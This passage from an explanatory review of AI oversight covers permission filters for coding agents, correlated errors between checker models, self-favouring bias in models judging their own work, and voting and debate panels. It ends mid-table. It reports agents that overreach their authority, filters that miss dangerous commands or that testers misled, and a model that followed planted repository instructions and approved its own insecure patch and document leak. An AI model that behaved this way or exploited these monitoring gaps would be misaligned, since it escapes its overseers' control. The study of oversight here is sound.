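Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. When the filter also read the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, it did worse on the dangerous cases. When it read only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

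### Commands that look harmless

A filter can't always predict what a command will do from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files and recompiling a program. A settings file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command text can remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

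Researchers built 102 test tasks in which a routine tool secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also built Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in isolation, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the model's reason.

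| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approving model | 71.6% | none |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report of what a command had actually done, the model could prevent harm only by treating every command as suspect. Asking it to predict the command's effects reduced harm further, but it didn't block fewer of the safe commands that were paired with harmful ones. With the report, it blocked almost none of those safe commands.

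Auto mode, by contrast, blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the filter, so these figures are better evidence about the design than about the product. They also chose tasks in which the command itself doesn't show whether it is dangerous. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. Trial runs have limits too, because restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or undo a change on somebody else's server. Caper therefore cuts off network access while the command runs.

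Filters also do poorly when requests are ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks where the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The filter in its auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it never checks edits to project files, which made up 37% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it still missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

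Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose unusually difficult cases. But it does mean a company can't assume the published error rates will hold for its own work, particularly if its staff tend to give agents vague instructions.

Anthropic has since given the filter more information about the workspace. For example, when a command could discard unsaved changes, the filter's input now shows whether there are any.

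### The comparison with people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscriptions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

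| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the filter missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, hardly more than the filter alone. The testers' rejection rate for these commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the filter's rate stayed the same.

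The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the study compares the filter with inattentive review. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. One dangerous request among dozens of routine ones is also easy to miss. People can pay more attention than this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. The company that sells the filter also designed and published the study, which reports how many dangerous commands the filter stopped but not how many harmless ones it blocked in the same sessions.

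People did much better in a small independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of those 7. Overreach was frequent in this experiment, and participants saw plain-language descriptions instead of technical commands. Some approvals of the overreaching actions were also reasonable, since one of those actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight.

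Another group in the experiment saw only the 10 actions that a model had flagged, including all 7 that went too far. They blocked 53.9%, so a shorter, more relevant list didn't make them noticeably stricter. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all 7, along with 3 of the 11 actions the user needed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing different work.

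### Auto-review in Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar filter, called Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the network. Codex has to request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review sends that request to a separate agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security rules and the action's likely effect.

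In a sample of 10,000 agent actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

Codex relies mainly on the sandbox, whose limits apply regardless of a model's judgement, and uses the reviewing agent for exceptions. Auto mode sends every system command to the filter unless a rule already covers it. Codex's approach requires fewer judgements by a model, but its reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the project's own files.

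OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its authority. This figure isn't comparable with the 83% for Anthropic's auto mode, which was tested on real cases. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. That rate shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but it is weak evidence of safety, because users approve nearly everything, including some things they shouldn't.

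Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers who tried to mislead Auto-review sometimes succeeded, and they don't expect such filters to ever provide firm guarantees.

### Refused work and transferred trust

Average refusal rates don't show which users are refused most often. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did. An average of 5 refusals per 10,000 is negligible for most people but could be a nuisance for a toxicologist, whose ordinary questions resemble the prohibited ones.

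Wrong blocks add up over a long agent session. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, a session with 200 such actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore tells the agent why and lets it try another way instead of ending the session. It turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A wrong block then usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

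The other drawback is harder to measure. A user who approves every action has a chance to notice a bad one. In auto mode, most actions run without anyone looking, so the user may learn that the filter missed a bad action only after it does damage. The same filter also serves every customer, so a type of action it misjudges can get through for all of them at the same time.

For many users the realistic alternative to a filter is no review at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had turned off all approvals, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully.

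Sending all doubtful cases to a person wouldn't solve the problem. In the example with 10,000 actions, the two stages disagree about roughly 810 actions, of which one is dangerous. A user would have to read all of them carefully to find it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with each request and found that more frequent requests can make a system less safe.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user can arrange this with a fixed rule that tells Claude Code to ask before using a certain tool. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, such a rule applies in every mode, so Claude Code asks the user even if the filter would have allowed the action.

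## Why models make the same mistakes and favour their own work

The obvious answer to a checker that misses too much is a second checker. But a second checker helps only if it catches bad outputs that the first one misses, and two language models often miss the same ones. A model that checks its own work may also be too lenient with it. Three different effects are involved, and people often confuse them:

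- Correlated errors: two models get the same thing wrong more often than chance would predict. This can happen even if neither model favours the other's work.
- Self-preference: a model rates its own writing, or writing in a similar style, more highly than human readers do.
- Self-attribution bias: a model judges an action more kindly when the conversation presents that action as its own. The action itself stays the same.

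Shared mistakes and a model's bias towards its own work need different remedies. Starting a new conversation may stop a model from excusing its own action, for example, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### How correlation weakens a second checker

Suppose a system blocks an output if either of two checkers objects, and each checker misses 10% of bad outputs. If the misses are independent, only 1% of bad outputs get past both checkers (10% of 10%). In general, if each checker misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, then

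share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means both checkers miss the same outputs. If each checker's miss rate m is 0.1 and the correlation r is 0.5, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the outputs.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
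| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker in the 10% column catches 45% of what the first one misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if their errors were independent. Wrongly assuming independence is even more misleading for better checkers. If each checker misses 1% of errors, then at the same correlation both miss an error about 50 times as often as that assumption predicts.

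A second checker can add little if it misses too much, even when its misses are only weakly correlated with the first checker's. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between the filter's misses and the human testers' misses, but the testers missed too many commands to add much to the filter.

### Programs written by separate teams

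Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs on the same input and uses the majority result. Chen and Avizienis expected that programmers working independently would rarely make identical mistakes.

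In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

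Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those inputs too. If these two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

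Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility was that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all did the same task. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson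 Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already built a mathematical model of how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. The key idea is that some inputs are more difficult than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. One program then fails with probability E[θ], and two separately written programs both fail with probability

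E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

The same reasoning applies to checkers. Suppose that 20 of 100 bad outputs are hard to recognise, and that each checker misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each checker then misses 10 outputs. If two checkers' misses are independent within the hard outputs, both will miss about 5 of the same ones. That is five times the 1 output expected if their misses were independent across all 100. Adding a third checker of the same kind would still leave 2 or 3 bad outputs undetected.

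N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because writing every program several times was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used the published answers from two leaderboards.

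| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option when both err | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Whatever their cause, shared errors make checking less effective. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Suppose a checker does this and fails on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If they agreed on only 33%, it would accept about 17%.

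Kim and colleagues then estimated which pairs of models agree most. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. Accuracy had a separate effect. On Helm, agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when they had the same developer. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

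To measure similarity, researchers have to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree often by chance. The two checkers in the first example each judge 90% of the bad outputs correctly, so they would give the same verdict on 82% of them even if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they give the same verdict on 91%. A standard measure divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible:

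(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems that write long answers.

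Similarity also affects judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In multiple-choice tests on the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

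Shared errors alone can produce what could look like favouritism. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, that model gave credit for every wrong answer it shared with them. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

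A checker with a very different design doesn't necessarily make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, which makes it far cheaper. The judges marked 5,003 items from seven benchmarks that include human judgments.

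Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at the cases where a decision model was most confident but disagreed with the human verdict. The language models repeated Jev's verdict in 96.0% of these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors. The Decider is itself a fine-tuned language model, so its design may differ less from the other language models than it appears to.

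Some of these apparent errors may come from the human labels. On most of the benchmarks with graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Still, the overlap in errors limited how much combining models could improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that keep a decision model's confident verdicts and send the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, these systems were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. A second stage can raise accuracy only where it is right and the first stage is wrong, so the main benefit was lower cost.

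Differences between models can help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had been specialised for the task. The small models were right 79.2% of the time on average, and training on their answers raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gain was larger when the two models' mistakes were less similar, though this relationship was much weaker once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

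### Preference for a model's own writing

A model comparing two texts can also favour its own when neither contains a mistake. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, some written by the models and some by people. Each model tended to prefer its own summaries. Quality alone can't explain this, because when two models each prefer their own summary over the other's, at most one of them can be right.

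The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 picked out its own in 73.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got above 90% after training on 500 examples. Models that were better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more strongly.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but their evidence is mixed. When they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either. These old models were also inconsistent judges, and Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries changed places. Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, also in 2024: models give higher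 scores to text they find predictable, and they find their own text predictable. If so, a model could favour its own style without recognising it, and removing the writer's name would not help.

### Acceptance of a model's own errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six. Each judgment took place in a new conversation, and the prompt did not identify which model had written the answer.

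All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Jin and colleagues adjusted for some models accepting more answers overall and for some models' errors being harder for every checker to catch. After these adjustments, the odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

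The main cause seems to be that models repeat their mistakes. When the models solved the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A model that misreads an image once will usually misread it again. Self-attribution bias can't explain the result, because nothing in the conversation presented the answer as the model's own. A preference for familiar wording may have contributed.

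These models were poor checkers in general. On average, a model accepted 71% of its own wrong answers. After five rounds of checking and correction, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. At most 6% had been corrected. Stronger models may do better, and the same study found that false acceptance was less common with ordinary images.

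### Leniency towards a model's own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the neutral version, the user showed the model an action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the self-attributed versions, the action was part of the model's own previous message, or the model produced and rated it in a single response. Many programming assistants use a self-attributed setup when a user asks them to review what they have just written.

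In one setting, the model followed instructions planted in a code repository and wrote an insecure patch. It was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as its own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts toward stricter judgments also occurred, but were five to ten times rarer.

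The bias makes a checker worse at telling good work from bad. In neutral conversations, the checker rated a working patch higher than a failing one in about 99% of pairs. The share fell to 92% when the patch was in the checker's previous message, and to 89% when the checker wrote and rated the patch in one response. The ratings of failing patches rose the most. Giving a checker more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

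In a new conversation, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody usually changed the model's average risk rating by no more than half a point out of 10. This differs from the label-swapping result for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but those older models chose between summaries rather than rating risk.

The bias was usually strongest when the model really had written the action. When Khullar and colleagues presented another model's patch as the checker's own, the effect often disappeared. In their test on a fixed collection of such patches, the checker still ranked 99% of the pairs correctly. A company that tests its checker on a collection like this could therefore miss the problem completely. In some settings, including risky computer use, the bias also appeared with actions from other sources. All the conversations were short and fairly simple, so the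 size of the bias in a long working session is unknown.

### Models that agree with themselves

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that models whose judgments are consistent with their own outputs can be more prone to certain mistakes. This complicates the choice of a reviewer, because a model's reviews are also hard to rely on if its judgments contradict its own outputs.

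Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. A model could answer the original question correctly, rewrite it correctly, and still fail to choose "none of the above". They gave each model a consistency score across 12 kinds of test and 491 concepts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with itself.

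They compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes from a physician-confirmed collection. At the same level of medical knowledge, a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This may be because a model that misunderstands a concept will apply the same misunderstanding when it writes and when it checks.

The evidence for this dilemma is limited. The pattern comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, the concepts it handled most consistently were not the ones on which it made the most mistakes. The association also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then assesses it. A model that tends to approve everything would also score well on many consistency tests. The results show that a model's agreement with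 itself is poor evidence that it is right, but they don't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

### Which remedies work

Hiding the author's name is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Panickssery and colleagues found that a model may recognise its own text without a label, and Jin and colleagues found that models accepted more of their own errors even when nobody told them who had written the text. Hiding names could help when a judge compares named products, since labels swayed two of the older models on one set of summaries.

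Having the checker judge an action in a new conversation works much better against self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying in the action and the necessary background. This takes more computing than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the existing conversation. Auto mode in Claude Code goes further by removing the agent's own explanations. But a new conversation doesn't change what the model knows, and An and colleagues found the same limit when checking proofs.

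A checker from another developer avoids both of these biases towards its own work, and should also reduce shared errors. Going by Kim and colleagues' figures for HuggingFace, two otherwise average models with the same developer and architecture would choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time when both err. With different developers and architectures, they would do so about 40% of the time, which is still three times the rate expected from random choice. This improvement is worth having, but it may disappear if the other developer's model is a weaker checker overall.

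Smaller changes, such as a new prompt or a different role for the same model, probably do less to prevent shared mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded that minor differences in human programmers' development environments were unlikely to prevent many shared faults.

Jin and colleagues tried to get a more independent check from the same model by making it answer a narrower question. Their method, MirageCheck, applies only to answers that the model has already accepted:

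1. The model answers the original question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. If one answer says "left lung" and the other "right lung", the question might be which side the shadow is on.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
3. The model receives this observation with both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The first answer stands only if the observation supports it.

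This procedure lowered the false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method in which the model judged the question again without relying on the first answer. But the observation still comes from the same model. In an earlier version of the test, the procedure caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones.

Outside information can break the link more completely. Whether a program crashes when it runs doesn't depend on any model's assessment of the code, and a reference answer or a cited document can supply a fact that both models lack. But the information has to come from a separate source. If a model misinterprets a specification and then writes both the program and the tests, the tests may contain the same error. The students who forgot one of the two angles would presumably have forgotten to test for it as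 well.

A company can measure how well its chosen remedy works by collecting a sample of bad outputs from the generator it actually uses and recording which ones each checker misses and which ones both miss. Measuring each checker's miss rate separately and multiplying the two assumes that the checkers' misses are independent, which is what the company needs to test.

Such a measurement works well for common errors but not for very rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that two checkers together miss no more than 0.01% of bad outputs, a company would have to test them on about 30,000 bad outputs and find none that both missed. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argued that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs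 fail independently.

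## Panels, debates and teams of models

In the arrangements described so far, a checker has some power over a generator's output. The models in a panel are peers, so the system needs a way to turn their answers into one. Microsoft's Council leaves that step to the user. Most panels take a vote, and some let the models discuss the question first.

### Votes and the jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter picks the right one with probability p. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

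p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 64.8% if p is 60%. The theorem has two conditions: each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters must make their mistakes independently. If both hold, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each voter is usually wrong, a larger panel does worse.

| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
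|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Different language models rarely meet the second condition, because they share many errors. Voting among repeated answers from one model has a related problem, because it favors the model's usual answer whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on 70 of 100 two-choice questions, and a 20% chance on the other 30. With one answer per question, it gets 48 right on average. With a majority vote over a very large number of answers per question, it gets 70 right, which is all of the first group and none of the second.

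With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough panel will almost always be right even if each voter is right well under half the time, as long as voters are more likely to pick the right answer than any other. Their main result applies only above K/Δ² voters, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, the panel needs more than 100 voters. They also prove a separate result for small panels.

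### Discussion and layers

In 2023 Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate, in which models discuss a question before they vote. It has no judge and no assigned sides, unlike the safety proposal called debate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, follow the same procedure:

1. Each model answers the question independently.
2. Each model reads the others' answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own answer.
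3. The models repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program returns the most common final answer.

Du and colleagues reported that debate improved on a single model's arithmetic, factual answers and biographies.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) groups mixture-of-agents, a 2024 method, with other ensembles of different models. The method arranges the models in layers. Those in the first layer each write an answer, those in the next layer read all the answers and write new ones, and a final model combines the results. This suits long texts, where no two answers match, so a program can't count votes. But the final model can discard a good answer from an earlier layer.

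### Whether discussion improves on a vote

Debate ends in a vote, so when it beats a single answer, the improvement may come from the voting rather than the discussion. To separate the two, Choi and colleagues took five copies of the same small model and compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after discussion. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
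|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Plain voting scored higher than debate, even though two rounds of debate required three times as many answers. For Qwen, however, the gap comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. The two methods were level on average across the other six benchmarks. For Llama, voting was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks.

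Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of belief. Each debater has some points for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability equal to its share of the points. When the debater reads an answer, it adds one point to that answer. Suppose every debater starts with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each then reads five answers. On average three are right and two are wrong, which gives 9 points out of 15, or 60% again. The figure rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 40% if all five are wrong. The expected share of points for the right answer never changes, which makes the belief a "martingale".

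Discussion also makes the debaters' answers less independent, because every debater responds to the same earlier answers. In this example, a vote among five debaters is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 67.5% after one round.

The argument assumes that debaters count answers and ignore the quality of the reasoning. If good arguments persuade models more than bad ones do, discussion should help. Ferreira and colleagues found some evidence of this. Debaters switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. But debaters who just joined the majority would produce the same pattern, because the majority is right more often than an individual, and a plain vote gets that benefit without any discussion.

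### Comparisons with equal budgets

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most thorough of these comparisons on 23 open models. Three copies of a model debated over three rounds, writing nine answers in all. For comparison, the same model answered nine times independently, and a program picked the majority answer.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
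| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting differed clearly only on common-sense questions, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the models had to read one another's answers. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

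Debate also did no better than voting when teams combined different models. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4%, and a vote among the same models scored 89.4%. Mixed panels can still be worthwhile, since some panels of weaker models beat their best member by more than 10 points on knowledge questions. Voting brought a larger gain than debate on those questions.

Assigning personas to copies of one model made debate worse. On common-sense questions, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and three very different ones lowered it by 4.4.

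Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could distort other studies. Long discussions filled the space some models had for text, so these models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate scored 1.8 points below voting, but the two were level once the researchers gave the models more space.

One model can also spend the whole budget on a single line of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one model with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. Each had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. With 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% accuracy, and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens they were nearly level, at 42.6% and 42.0%. Debate was clearly ahead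 only with 100 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with a result from information theory. An agent writes its messages from what it has read and worked out, so the messages can't contain more information about the right answer than the agent already had:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the right answer, C is everything available to the agent, M is its messages, and I measures shared information. A perfect reasoner would therefore lose nothing by working alone. But real models don't use all the information they have, so this is a weak guide to how they perform. For example, the text of a mathematics problem already determines the answer, but a model may still fail to find it.

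### How a correct minority gives way

Debate, unlike voting, could save a right answer that only one model has found, but often that model abandons it. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the worst case, debaters adopted the majority answer 85.5% of the time. Models that corrected their own work alone were at least as accurate as the debating teams and used less than half as many tokens.

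*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures how much support a model needs to resist a wrong answer. Each model had seven peers, and the researchers varied how many of them opposed the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model accepted the wrong answer.

| Allies among the seven peers | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium models (7 to 14 billion) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
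|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In similar experiments with people, a single ally greatly reduces conformity. One ally didn't help the small and medium models, which mostly kept giving the wrong answer until its supporters were close to losing their majority. Large models conformed less with each additional ally.

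Conformity often does no harm, because the majority is usually right. When the majority is wrong, a vote without discussion would have failed too, but discussion may also make the panel unanimous, which hides the disagreement that could have warned the user. Five matching answers after a discussion may reflect only one independent judgement. A system can keep a record of the disagreement by saving the answers from before the discussion.

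### Teams that divide the work

Agents can also split a task between them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: a coordinator gives work to three agents, then checks and combines their results.
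- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also send one another messages.

They tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent, so a gain of 81% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

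| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
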